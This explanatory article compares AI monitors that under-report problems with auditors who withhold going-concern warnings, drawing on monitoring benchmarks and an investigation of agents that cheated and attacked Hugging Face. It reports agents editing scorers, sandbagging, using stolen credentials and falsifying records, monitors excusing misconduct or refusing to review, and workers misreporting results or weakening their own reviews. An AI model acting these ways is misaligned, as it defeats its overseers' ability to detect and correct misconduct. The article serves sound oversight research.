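# Why AI monitors under-report problems, and what research on reluctant auditors suggests

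## What does it mean for a monitor to under-report, and why compare it with an auditor?

An AI monitor is a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, that checks another AI system's work or conduct and reports what it finds. The system under review is usually an agent, a language model with tools that can run code, edit files and work unsupervised for hours. AI companies run so many agents that their staff could read only a small fraction of the output, so they use other models to read it. This only helps if the monitor reports the problems, and several studies and investigations have found monitors giving more reassuring verdicts than the evidence supports. Accounting has a similar, older problem, which is that auditors often give no warning before a company collapses. Researchers have long tried to work out how often auditors miss the signs and how often they are reluctant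 to report them.

### What a monitor does

Most public knowledge of monitoring inside AI companies comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research group GovAI, identifies no other company that had published on the subject. Both companies use agents for internal work, including safety research and training new models. They worry that a misaligned agent, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could use its access to do damage. So separate models read transcripts of the agents' actions and flag suspicious activity. Human reviewers then judge whether the flagged activity is concerning and decide what to do. This monitoring is "offline", meaning it happens after the agent has acted, so a flag can start an investigation or a repair but cannot stop the act.

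*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes an early form of OpenAI's system, in which a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed each session after it ended, looking for behaviour that conflicted with the user's intent or the company's security rules. By October the system had more stages, which *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) lists in order: activation probes (small detectors that work on a model's internal numerical states instead of its text), a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 lists automatic offline monitoring of its coding agent, Claude Code, among its safeguards, along with checks on proposed code changes.

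OpenAI's monitor had access to the agent's written reasoning as well as its actions. This "chain of thought" is the text a model produces while working towards an answer, and in it the agent sometimes says plainly what it is doing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, recommends investing in this kind of monitoring for that reason. It also concedes that the method, like every other known form of AI oversight, misses some misbehaviour.

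A monitor can fail to flag a real problem, which is a miss, or flag a transcript in which nothing is wrong, which is a false alarm. A problem that the monitor does flag can still be missed if the company's later filters or human reviewers discard the flag. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks (transcripts that staff have constructed to contain harmful actions), but GovAI points out that it does not publish how many of those transcripts reach a human after later filtering. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated monitors that flagged faulty training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. In some cases human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives, and the faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anyone who saw only the outcome would have wrongly concluded that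 the monitors had missed the problem.

### What an auditor does

A financial auditor is an outside accountant who examines a company's accounts and publishes an opinion on whether they are fair. Accounts normally assume that the company is a "going concern", meaning that it can stay in business and pay its debts when they are due. The auditor has to consider whether that assumption holds.

In the United States, auditors of listed companies follow *AS 2415*, a standard from their regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The auditor first considers whether the findings of the ordinary audit, taken together, point to possible "substantial doubt" about the company's survival for up to one year after the date of the accounts. Relevant findings include recurring losses, a loan default or the loss of a main customer. An auditor who believes there is such doubt must then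 obtain management's plans for dealing with the trouble, such as selling assets, borrowing, cutting costs or raising new capital, and assess how likely they are to work. If the doubt remains, the audit report must include a going-concern warning, which is a paragraph containing the words "substantial doubt" and "going concern".

An auditor hears the company's explanation before reaching a verdict, much as a monitor reads an agent's reasoning before judging the agent. Center for Audit Quality's *Going Concern* summarises an accounting rule change that requires a company's managers to make their own disclosures when they conclude that substantial doubt exists. The auditor assesses management's evaluation as part of the audit. The PCAOB has a project on how to revise its standard, partly because of this change.

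Audit research also distinguishes two errors. A missed warning, or Type II error, occurs when a company fails although its last audit report carried no going-concern warning. A false warning, or Type I error, occurs when a company receives the warning and survives. Both labels depend on what happened later, so a sound judgment can count as an error. If an auditor correctly puts ten companies at a 30% risk of failure and warns about all of them, about seven will survive and be counted as false warnings, even though the auditor made no mistake. Under the auditing standard, auditors are not responsible for predicting the future, a failure soon after a clean report does not in itself show poor work, and nobody should take the lack of a warning as assurance.

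A monitor's question is somewhat easier to answer than an auditor's. An offline monitor reads the transcript after the agent has acted, so there is usually a correct answer about whether the agent cheated or broke a rule, even if people argue about borderline cases. A monitor's miss is therefore better evidence of a mistake than an auditor's missed warning.

### Three causes of silence

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, describe a case from a collection of agent logs compiled by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI's o3 model was asked to write a program to solve a coding-contest problem. It found that it shared a software library with the program that graded it, and it edited the scoring function so that every submission would pass. It also wrote in its chain of thought that the official scorer would now accept anything. Every model that Hall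 and Thompson used as a monitor agreed with the human reviewers that this was cheating.

Small changes to that case would have produced silence, for quite different reasons.

In one version, the evidence never reaches the monitor, perhaps because the log omits the edit or because nobody gives the monitor the log. Anthropic says it watched some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews afterward, on only a sample of evaluation transcripts. According to an outside commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the cyber incidents that led the company to raise its misalignment rating all took place on a surface that it sampled at a rate of 0.2%. Even a complete transcript may contain less evidence than it used to. OpenAI found its GPT-6 Astra model less likely than a predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. Auditing rules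 allow auditors a similar excuse. AS 2415 does not require any procedure designed solely to look for signs of failure, because the rest of the audit is expected to reveal them.

In another version, the monitor sees the edit but mistakes it for an ordinary bug fix. Similarly, an auditor might read a hopeless refinancing plan and believe it. In both cases the evidence was available, but the reader lacked the skill, attention or background knowledge to interpret it.

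The remaining possibility is that the monitor works out what happened but does not report it plainly. Its reasoning might describe the edit as cheating while its report passes the run, or mentions "a deviation from the expected workflow" in the ninth paragraph. Only this case is reluctance, a term that describes a pattern in what the monitor writes and implies nothing about feelings. Auditing has a rule against the milder form, in which the report mentions the problem but leaves readers free to discount it. A footnote to AS 2415 forbids conditional wording in the warning paragraph, and one of its examples of unacceptable text says there is substantial doubt *unless* the company obtains financial support.

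The three causes need different remedies. Better logging doesn't help if the monitor already has the evidence, and a more capable model may still leave its findings out of its report. But the causes look the same from outside, because each can produce a report of no problems. One way to tell them apart is to keep the evidence the same and change something that should not matter, such as who did the work or the consequences of a warning for whoever gives it. If the verdict changes, missing evidence can't explain the change. Another way is to compare the monitor's final report with its reasoning, or with a probability it gives when asked.

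The line between failing to recognise a problem and declining to report it is blurry. An auditor who would be worse off for giving a warning may talk himself into believing management's plan, and then report what he sincerely believes. METR encountered something similar when it used AI agents to investigate a security incident. In a passage that Hall and Thompson quote, it warned that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent under review. It is hard to tell whether a monitor that does this has missed the problem or excused it. "Leniency" is a useful word for such cases because it covers any systematic tendency, at any stage of the process, to judge a case as less serious than the evidence warrants.

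### When should a monitor or auditor speak up?

Two separate quantities determine how often a reporter (a monitor or an auditor) stays silent about a real problem. Detection ability is how well the reporter tells problem cases from sound ones, and the reporting threshold is how sure the reporter must be before saying anything. Better detection can reduce both misses and false alarms, while a lower threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms. Hall and Thompson ran into this tradeoff when they tried harder to catch every real problem and had to sift through more false alarms.

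Where the threshold should sit depends on what the errors cost. Let *p* be the probability, given the evidence, that there is a real problem. Let C_miss be the cost of staying silent when there is one and C_false the cost of a flag when there is none, and suppose for now that correct reports cost nothing. Silence then has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss, and a flag has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_false. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

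*p* × C_miss > (1 − *p*) × C_false,

which rearranges to

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If the public loses 100 from a miss and 5 from a false alarm, it wants a flag whenever *p* exceeds 5/105, or just under 5%. The person or system reporting may face different losses. If the reporter loses 20 from a miss and 30 from a false alarm, the same formula puts its threshold at 30/50, or 60%. When the evidence supports a probability of 30%, the public therefore wants a flag but the reporter stays silent.

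| At *p* = 30% | Expected cost of silence | Expected cost of a flag | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 30 | 3.5 | Flag |
| Reporter | 6 | 21 | Silence |

The reporter and the public agree completely about the evidence but disagree about whether to report it. When *p* is between roughly 5% and 60%, the reporter stays silent about cases the public would want to hear about. Estimating *p* more accurately won't change the reporter's decision in a case where *p* really is 30%.

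Only the ratio of the two penalties matters. Raising the penalty for a miss from 20 to 600 would make this reporter's ratio match the public's, and so would leaving that penalty at 20 and cutting the penalty for a false alarm from 30 to 1.

The assumption that a reporter loses nothing by giving a correct warning is generous, because delivering accurate bad news can also hurt the reporter. Let *d* be the reporter's loss from a correct warning. As long as *d* is smaller than C_miss, the threshold becomes C_false / (C_false + C_miss − *d*). With *d* at 10, the reporter in the example doesn't warn until the probability of a problem reaches 75%. Once *d* reaches 20, a correct warning hurts the reporter as much as a miss, so the reporter gains nothing by warning even when certain.

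A high threshold can be reasonable, though, because real problems may be rare, and then even a good monitor's flags are mostly wrong. Suppose 1 transcript in 1,000 contains a real problem, and a monitor catches 80% of the problems but also flags 5% of the sound transcripts. Hall and Thompson's strongest monitors achieved about these rates on agents that hid their abilities. Out of 100,000 transcripts, the monitor will correctly flag 80 and wrongly flag 4,995. A flagged transcript then has a 1.6% chance of containing a problem, which is below even the public's threshold in the example. This is a good reason for companies to put second and third reviewers behind the first monitor, but those reviewers will spend nearly all their time on false alarms and have an incentive to get used to dismissing them.

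AS 2415 does not define "substantial doubt" as a percentage, so each auditor has to set a threshold. A monitor instructed to flag "suspicious" behaviour has to do the same.

### Why the comparison is worth making

Auditors and monitors both judge someone else's work under uncertainty, often after reading that party's own account of it, and both report to people who have not seen the evidence. Reporting a problem can do harm in both settings. A monitor's false alarm takes up a reviewer's time and may halt useful work, and an auditor's going-concern warning can frighten the lenders a struggling company needs. Auditing also has a public record of what happened next, which AI monitoring mostly lacks. Researchers can compare auditors' warnings with which companies later failed, across many firms, and see what changed when the rules or incentives did.

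Unlike an auditor, a model has no fees to lose and no career to protect. In the worked example, the reporter's 20 and 30 stand for money and reputation when the reporter is an audit firm, but for a model they can only summarise how it behaves. If a monitor acts as though it had something to lose from false alarms, that tendency must come from its training, the wording of its instructions, or the people who run it, who have budgets and deadlines and adjust it until it stops wasting their time.

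## How often do AI monitors miss problems, and do their errors lean one way?

To test whether monitors miss problems more often than they raise false alarms, researchers need transcripts for which they already know the right verdict. Some of the transcripts must be free of problems, because a monitor that flags everything would get a perfect score on a set of only bad ones. Several teams have run tests like this since late 2025. In the broadest test, the best monitors missed under 10% of the problems and the worst missed about 70%.

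### Twenty-two monitors on the same cases

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) paired 1,505 examples of misbehaviour with 1,505 benign responses to the same tasks, and had 22 models judge each response. The pairing stops a monitor from scoring well just by distrusting certain kinds of task.

The team established the right answer differently for each of three groups of examples. For safety violations, such as complying with a harmful request or writing insecure code, it took pairs from existing datasets. Some of those labels record only which of two replies people preferred, so a monitor's verdict may sometimes be defensible even when it counts as an error. For sycophancy, where a model agrees with the user against its own better answer, the team added a misleading cue to a question, such as a user's claim to be certain of a wrong answer. It kept a case only if the same model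 answered correctly without the cue and switched to the wrong answer with it. For specification gaming, where a model exploits a loophole in a task to score well without doing the work, the team planted the loophole, for example by telling the model that the system would accept the model's own report of whether its tests passed. It counted a response as gaming only if two reviewers agreed.

GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest miss rates, but low miss rates often came with high false-alarm rates. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had the third-lowest miss rate of the 22 models and the second-highest false-alarm rate, while GPT-oss-120b had the lowest false-alarm rate and the fourth-highest miss rate. Across all the models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.54. It would be much stronger if the models differed only in their reporting thresholds, so they also differ in their ability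 to detect problems. A few, such as GLM-4.7, had fairly low rates of both errors.

Whether monitors erred toward misses or false alarms also depended on the subject. They caught most safety violations but raised many false alarms on the matching benign cases. With sycophancy, they missed many cases and raised few false alarms. If monitors were lenient in general, their errors should lean the same way on both subjects.

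The wording of the prompt also mattered. Yang and colleagues compared three prompts: one asked only for a verdict, one also required quoted evidence, and one included a few labelled examples. The table lists each monitor's misses first, then its false alarms.

| Monitor | Verdict only | Quoted evidence | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% / 32% | 25% / 50% | 18% / 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% / 41% | 13% / 53% | 22% / 35% |
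| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% / 36% | 7% / 58% | 11% / 46% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% / 39% | 20% / 36% | 30% / 29% |

The evidence prompt told monitors not to speculate, and to report no misbehaviour if the evidence was insufficient, but three of the four raised more false alarms. For those three, asking for evidence mostly lowered the threshold for reporting misbehaviour. For the fourth, Qwen3-14B, the false-alarm rate and the miss rate both fell, which a change of threshold alone can't explain.

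### What training a monitor fixed

The same team tried to build a better monitor by fine-tuning (further training) a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on 153,581 labelled examples covering safety violations and sycophancy. They left out specification gaming to test whether the training carried over to a kind of misbehaviour the monitor had not been trained on.

The training worked well on familiar problems. Misses on insecure code fell from 59% to zero, and false alarms from 29% to 2%. But misses on gaming in code rose from 49% to 70%. Yang and colleagues conclude that the training fails to generalise to unseen gaming, and they found the same pattern with a model twice the size.

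The false alarms complicate that conclusion. On gaming in code, the monitor flagged 51% of the gaming cases and 35% of the honest ones before training, and 30% and 7% afterwards. It flagged much less, but each flag was considerably stronger evidence of gaming. The training seems to have sharply raised the monitor's threshold for flagging without reducing its ability to detect gaming. Anyone who measured only misses would have thought the monitor had simply become worse.

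Training on sycophancy questions alone had the opposite effect. That version caught 93% of gaming in code but also flagged 89% of honest code, so its flags barely helped distinguish one from the other.

Later evidence on training is more encouraging. *Training Deliberative Monitors for Black-Box Scheming Detection* reports that a trained Qwen3.5-27B detected scheming (an agent covertly pursuing its own aims) better than several smaller prompted models and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Qwen model was larger than the one trained in *AutoMonitor-Bench* and was trained differently, so the weak transfer found there may not apply to trained monitors in general.

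### Tests on real agent transcripts

Most *AutoMonitor-Bench* cases are answers to single requests. MALT (METR, 2025) is closer to real monitoring, with 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. It includes 103 unprompted cases of reward hacking, in which an agent games the scoring or ignores the rules of its task. People reviewed every transcript labelled as misbehaviour and 1,014 benign ones.

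MALT also covers sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. METR searched for natural cases and found no severe ones, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks or hold back. Another model then edited the instructions out of the agent's reasoning to make the agent appear to be acting on its own. METR warns that many of these cases are obvious and that real sandbagging could be much subtler.

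METR's best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging at a threshold that flagged 5% of benign transcripts. Hall and Thompson repeated the test in October 2026 with two of the original monitors (GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano) and three newer ones (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash). At the same false-alarm rate, the strongest caught nearly all the reward hacking, but the figure for sandbagging hardly changed, at around 80%. METR calls its reward-hacking estimates noisy because there are so few cases, so some of the apparent improvement in catching reward hacking may be chance.

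Sandbagging is probably harder to catch because less of it appears in the transcript. Tampering with a scoring program leaves altered code behind, but an agent that deliberately underperforms may just look like one that isn't very good. When METR hid the agents' written reasoning from the monitors, detection of sandbagging got worse but detection of reward hacking barely changed.

Even so, monitors sometimes missed obvious reward hacking. In one METR run, an agent asked to make a program faster instead replaced the clock function so that the scorer would measure a thousandth of the true running time. The monitor, o4-mini, gave the transcript a suspicion score of 0 out of 10 and wrote that the agent had improved the program through valid optimisation, without interfering with timers. Lowering the threshold would not have helped, because 0 is the lowest possible score. METR found that monitors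 rarely used the middle of the scale, which leaves operators with few useful thresholds.

These catch rates may also be somewhat too high. METR found its reward-hacking cases through unusual scores, keyword searches and some automated classification, so the test leaves out any case subtle enough to escape all three. METR's monitors also missed a few obvious cases in its own evaluations, which staff found by other means.

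Two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to review the logs and so produced no verdicts. Hall and Thompson suspect that a reworded prompt would have solved this, but they kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. Software that treats "no flag" as a pass would wrongly record a refusal as a judgment that the transcript is sound.

Anthropic tested a more intensive kind of review, in which a person worked with an automated auditing agent to investigate whole models. They identified all three models that overtly engaged in sabotage and flagged neither of the two benign ones. But the test was very small, and a method that misses half of all saboteurs would still catch all three one time in eight.

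### Modest error rates across 10,000 logs

Suppose a company has 10,000 agent logs and 1% of them contain a real problem, ten times the share in the earlier example. Its monitor still catches 80% of problems and flags 5% of logs without problems.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real problem | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

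Reviewers receive 575 flags, of which about 14% are right, so they read roughly six false alarms for every real problem. The monitor is still useful, because 1% of all logs contain a problem, compared with about 14% of flagged logs and 0.2% of unflagged ones. But the 9,425 unflagged logs, which nobody is likely to open, still contain 20 problems. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.8% for half the flags to be right at the same catch rate.

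METR chose 5% because its researchers had time to read about that many false alarms during an evaluation. A team with less time would need a stricter reporting threshold, so the same monitor would miss more problems.

Hall and Thompson conclude that monitors are not yet good enough where it is very important to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The estimate works by correcting for the known error rates. If *f* is the share of logs flagged, *t* the share of problems caught and *a* the false-alarm rate, then

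estimated share of bad logs = (*f* − *a*) / (*t* − *a*).

In the example, (5.75% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) gives 1%, the true rate. But when problems are rare, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can badly distort the estimate. If the monitor's real false-alarm rate on these logs were 6%, it would flag 674 of them, and a company still assuming 5% would estimate that 2.3% were bad, more than twice the true rate. So a company needs to hand-check a sample of its own logs before relying on such an estimate.

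### Evidence that monitors are too suspicious

Some tests have found monitors erring in the opposite direction. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) took transcripts of an agent that reads a user's emails and pays the user's debts, and padded them with irrelevant searches until some exceeded 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). They planted a violation in the malicious versions, such as a payment to an address with one letter changed, or a large forbidden payment split into three smaller ones. Seven Claude models acted as monitors and rated how suspicious each transcript was on a scale from 1 to 5.

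In transcripts of more than 30,000 tokens, monitors gave benign versions higher suspicion scores than malicious ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average gap between the two fell almost to zero above 50,000 tokens. No threshold can separate versions that receive the same scores, so the monitors were less able to detect problems as well as too suspicious. A higher threshold would have solved the problem if suspicion had risen equally for both versions.

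The team largely restored the difference by having one model extract a neutral record of the relevant facts and a second model judge only that record. The average difference then exceeded 1.5 points for most types of violation, even in the longest transcripts. This test is optimistic because the team wrote a separate extraction prompt for each type of violation, and a company doesn't usually know in advance what its agents will do wrong. The neutral record also sometimes gave the second model too little evidence that split payments were suspicious.

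With the ordinary prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 also refused to judge any split-payment transcript of up to 40,000 tokens, and it refused most of the longer ones. *Paranoid Monitors* attributes this to the model mistaking the review for a request to help with money laundering. Within this one study, monitors were too suspicious of some benign transcripts and gave no verdict on some malicious ones.

*Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) cites a result from Martin and Roger (2026) in which frontier monitors missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often after 800,000 tokens of benign activity. *Paranoid Monitors* found that length increased suspicion, but its transcripts were far shorter and its tasks were different, so the two findings are compatible. Long transcripts make monitors less accurate, but whether they miss more problems or raise more false alarms seems to depend on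 the setting.

Tests of AI reviewers on ordinary work also found errors in both directions. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that five models often rejected correct code as failing its requirements, and that more elaborate prompts could make them even more critical. The same models also accepted some faulty code. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) found that models leaned strongly towards approval when they judged feedback on 366 incorrect programs by high-school students. They accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught under 25% of the invalid feedback. Letting a minority of judges veto an item worked better than a majority vote, which is consistent with each judge being too ready to approve. This is the clearest case of leniency among these tests, although the judges were assessing teaching feedback and had no misconduct to report.

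### Leniency, weak detection or a shifting threshold?

Kezendirane's experiment separates detection from the reporting threshold better than most. An agent had to reconcile delivery orders, and its score was the share of listed orders marked complete. It could cheat by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking them complete without doing the work. It could also fail honestly and still get a score that was too high. The monitor reviewed 60 runs, of which 14 contained cheating and 35 were honest failures, and had to tell the two apart.

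With one prompt, a small monitor built on Llama 3.1 8B caught 4 of the 14 cheats and flagged none of the 35 honest failures. With another, it caught 13 cheats but also flagged 20 of the honest failures. The same monitor could therefore seem lenient or too suspicious, depending on the prompt. Yet its ability to rank the runs hardly changed. This is usually measured by the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen cheat receives a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest failure with an inflated score. The two prompts gave AUCs of 0.64 and 0.70, where guessing would give 0.5.

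A stronger monitor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.80 on the same runs with the first of those prompts, catching 9 of the 14 cheats and flagging one honest failure. The estimate is uncertain with so few cheats, but false alarms stayed low under every prompt Kezendirane tried. This monitor's greater detection ability let it catch more cheats without flagging many more honest runs.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) asked models to score responses from 0 to 10 and found that the models used different parts of the scale. It therefore set a separate cut-off for each model and each training environment, at the point where 5% of sound responses would be flagged. A 6 from one monitor may indicate more suspicion than an 8 from another, so a shared cut-off can make a monitor look lenient just because it tends to give lower scores.

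Other results are clearly failures of detection. In *BenchShield* (2026), a model had to identify reward hacking in 40 transcripts without seeing the records that show how the score was produced. It missed 65% of the hacks and flagged 62.5% of the legitimate runs, which is worse than chance. Making it stricter or more lenient about what it reported would not have fixed this. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, found that GPT-5.2 scored 45% when it judged coding transcripts one at a time and 63% when it compared them in groups. The score combines missed hacks and false alarms, so it doesn't show whether the errors lean one way. The improvement does suggest that monitors lack a sense of what normal work looks like and do better when they can see examples of it.

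One of Kezendirane's findings comes closer to a monitor excusing what it has seen. The test included a third way to cheat that no prompt mentioned, in which the agent pads the list with extra orders. An agent that has finished two of four required orders scores 50%. If it adds two unrequested orders and completes them, it has finished four of six and scores 67%. Gemini flagged none of the first 5 examples and none of 25 more. It usually described the padding accurately but judged the run to be incomplete work, even when the prompt defined manipulation as anything that raised the score without real progress.

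Kezendirane attributes this apparent reluctance to the monitor never connecting the extra orders with the higher score. Gemini's suspicion scores on the first five examples fit that explanation, since all were 0.10 or lower on a scale from 0 to 1. A monitor that recognised the cheat and held back should have shown more suspicion in its score than in its verdict. The small Llama monitor, given the full log, got a perfect score apparently without understanding the problem. It flagged all 25 of the later examples and none of 25 honest runs that resembled them, but its explanations described actions that had not happened.

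These tests therefore provide little evidence that AI monitors are lenient in general. Detection is weak when the misbehaviour is unfamiliar or leaves few traces, and the balance between misses and false alarms depends heavily on the model, the prompt and the chosen cut-off. The tests are much less informative about leniency that depends on circumstances. In nearly all of them, monitors judged somebody else's finished work and their verdicts had no consequences, so a monitor that was lenient only towards its own work could do well on every test.

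## What happens when AI agents investigate real incidents and review real work?

In a real investigation, unlike a controlled test, nobody knows the right verdict in advance. The monitor has to work out what happened, decide which parts matter and write an account for people who may never read the transcripts, so it can be lenient in how it words the account or in what it leaves out. The best-documented example comes from the summer of 2026, when three people investigating an incident at OpenAI relied on AI agents for most of the reading.

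### Three people and 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026 OpenAI was running agents on a benchmark of hacking tasks, many of which turned out to be impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for each other on a shared board, which they used to look for ways to cheat the scoring. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly to try to learn how the scorer worked.

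Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices trying to find out what the agents had done and why (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, and a copy of the message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. Most of the transcripts were very long, often millions of tokens each. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, estimates that the transcripts alone contain roughly 10,000 novels' worth of text.

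The investigators gave most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR calls analysis agents. A typical search began with a description of some behaviour, such as trying to deceive humans. GPT-5.6 Sol went through the transcripts in pieces, listed the most relevant entries in each piece and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another analysis agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, looked up parts of the transcripts, and wrote a report of its overall conclusions and the most noteworthy cases. The investigators read many of these reports and checked what they could. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The work used about $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's API, or roughly $300 per transcript, which OpenAI supplied free.

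A serious act could look minor by the end of this process for several reasons. If the first agent gave an entry a low rating, the second might never read it, and the investigators mostly saw what the second agent chose to write up. Checking was also hard, because messages and snippets of reasoning made little sense without a lot of context. METR says that in practice it had to defer substantially to the agents.

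### "Approval from the board"

METR warns that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent under review. In one example, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious draft code change to a private Hugging Face repository and described the change as temporary network diagnostics. The analysis agent's write-up did not clearly say that this was malicious and deceptive, and METR judged the write-up substantially misleading.

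The investigators then asked another analysis agent to review the same conduct. It replied that the first analysis agent may have overstated the concern, because the agent under review had approval from the board and, as far as it knew, might have had the repository owner's approval too. "The board" meant the other agents on the message board, which were also trying to cheat. Albergotti compares this to giving a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because his fellow robbers approved the job.

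A second reader helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first, but here both readers were the same model. The agents they were reading about treated the board as a real authority, asking for its consent and sometimes obeying its vetoes, and the second analyst seems to have accepted that authority too. Missing evidence is unlikely to explain this, since the analyst knew who had given the approval and cited the approval in the agent's favour. METR did not see either analyst plainly lie, and had no specific evidence that either had deliberately played down the deception.

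Another case is less clear. An agent reasoned that a different way of loading code would be "less suspicious", and METR listed this among the strongest examples of agents trying to avoid detection by humans. An analysis agent objected that the first agent was worried about software that rejects malicious-looking content, not about a person, and it may well be right. Anyone counting lenient verdicts would have to settle many cases like this one by reading much of each transcript.

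METR did not attempt such a count, so "often" is the investigators' impression. Measuring the rate would require people to read the transcripts behind a random sample of write-ups.

The cause is equally uncertain. The transcripts included the agents' reasoning, so the analysts read the agents' justifications at length. GPT-5.6 Sol also made up about 5% of the agents in the attack, so it was sometimes reviewing another copy of itself. Either fact could have made the analysts more sympathetic, but METR tested neither explanation.

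### Charity, exaggeration and plain mistakes

Lenient analysis agents could have affected the investigation's conclusions. For example, the conclusion that the agents only rarely reasoned about how to avoid detection by humans rests largely on the analysis agents' searches. OpenAI's researchers had formed the same impression, which gives it some independent support. But analysis agents inclined to read deceptive conduct charitably would probably have reported the same thing even if it were false. METR says it cannot rule out stronger cases that the searches missed.

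METR also worried about the opposite error, that the analysts had exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. When the investigators asked an agent to search the transcripts for anything interesting, many of its claims did not hold up. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten hits, of which only three to six were real.

Other mistakes had little to do with leniency or suspicion. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another made up differences between two datasets and reported them. An early search for deception missed that some agents had falsified parts of their own records. A later search written specifically to find such falsification turned up at least 96 transcripts containing it, but still missed several that the investigators knew about.

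Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, half-jokingly called the project a "slop-vestigation", after the slang for low-quality AI output. He found that the analysts' work was often wrong, overconfident, missing key details or very hard to understand, and that the investigators didn't learn parts of the story they now consider central until almost the end. Limited data explains some of these problems. For the first two visits, OpenAI had supplied only about 285 transcripts, which it later estimated covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity, so even a perfect analyst would have missed much of what happened.

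The investigators also considered whether the analysts were deceiving them. METR noticed no specific case of lying but is not confident that it would have caught one. It had some reason to worry, because GPT-5.6 Sol had cooperated with other agents in activity it recognised as unwanted, and reading about that cooperation might have encouraged more of it. Greenblatt saw no strong reason to think the analysts would try to sabotage the investigation.

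METR got somewhat better results by revising its prompts as it went along, and it thinks different prompting could partly solve many of the problems. It also believes that a reasonable human researcher, given similar instructions and enough time, would have avoided most of the AI analysts' errors. This is METR's estimate, because no human team repeated the work, but its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 had already found that agents had significantly worse judgment and reliability than human experts. Without AI analysts, nearly all of the 1,300 transcripts would have gone unread in the six days available.

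### What separate reviewers catch

Greenblatt had described related problems in April 2026, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. The post draws mostly on his experience using Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 for difficult research and programming tasks. He found that the models often played down problems in their own work. In one case, a model ran a script to set up some new computers, received error messages showing the script had failed, and reported that the task was done.

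Models also failed to volunteer problems in other agents' work. Greenblatt had several agents tackle the same task in parallel, then asked a model to merge their approaches and describe how they differed. One approach got its high score by blatantly cheating. The model did not clearly flag this, but said so immediately when asked. Greenblatt concludes that it had already known about the cheating.

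The model's summary gave enough detail for a careful reader to spot the cheating, so it had the relevant facts. It is harder to tell whether the model had already judged them to be cheating, because the question may have prompted it to consider the matter for the first time. Greenblatt also found that models sometimes took "look for issues" as a hint that there was one, and once a model repeatedly asked him where the issue was when there was none. Asking directly may therefore do little more than lower the threshold at which models report a problem.

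Using a separate copy of the model as a reviewer helped. When Greenblatt told the reviewer to be critical and not to trust existing write-ups, it gave a reasonable picture of fairly straightforward work. Reviewers often told the agent that had done the task that it was greatly overselling its results. They were much more likely to miss cheating unless someone told them to look for it and what kind to look for. METR's two later searches for deception followed the same pattern.

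Some of the remaining failures happened because the worker could influence its own review. Workers that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that made the review much less critical. When a reviewer pointed out unfinished work, the worker might answer that it had run out of time, although there was no deadline, or that it had left that part for future work. Reviewers often accepted these excuses. Occasionally, a worker's write-up convinced a reviewer that the work was sound even though the reviewer had been told to look for the exact type of cheating the worker had done.

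Reviewers' ratings could also be a poor guide to progress, partly because runs that involved cheating achieved less but looked better. Choosing between runs by rating would therefore tend to favor the ones that involved cheating. Greenblatt thinks the reviewers made these mistakes because they were gullible and the workers' write-ups were misleading. If he is right, some reviewers that seem lenient are sincerely reporting what another agent persuaded them to believe.

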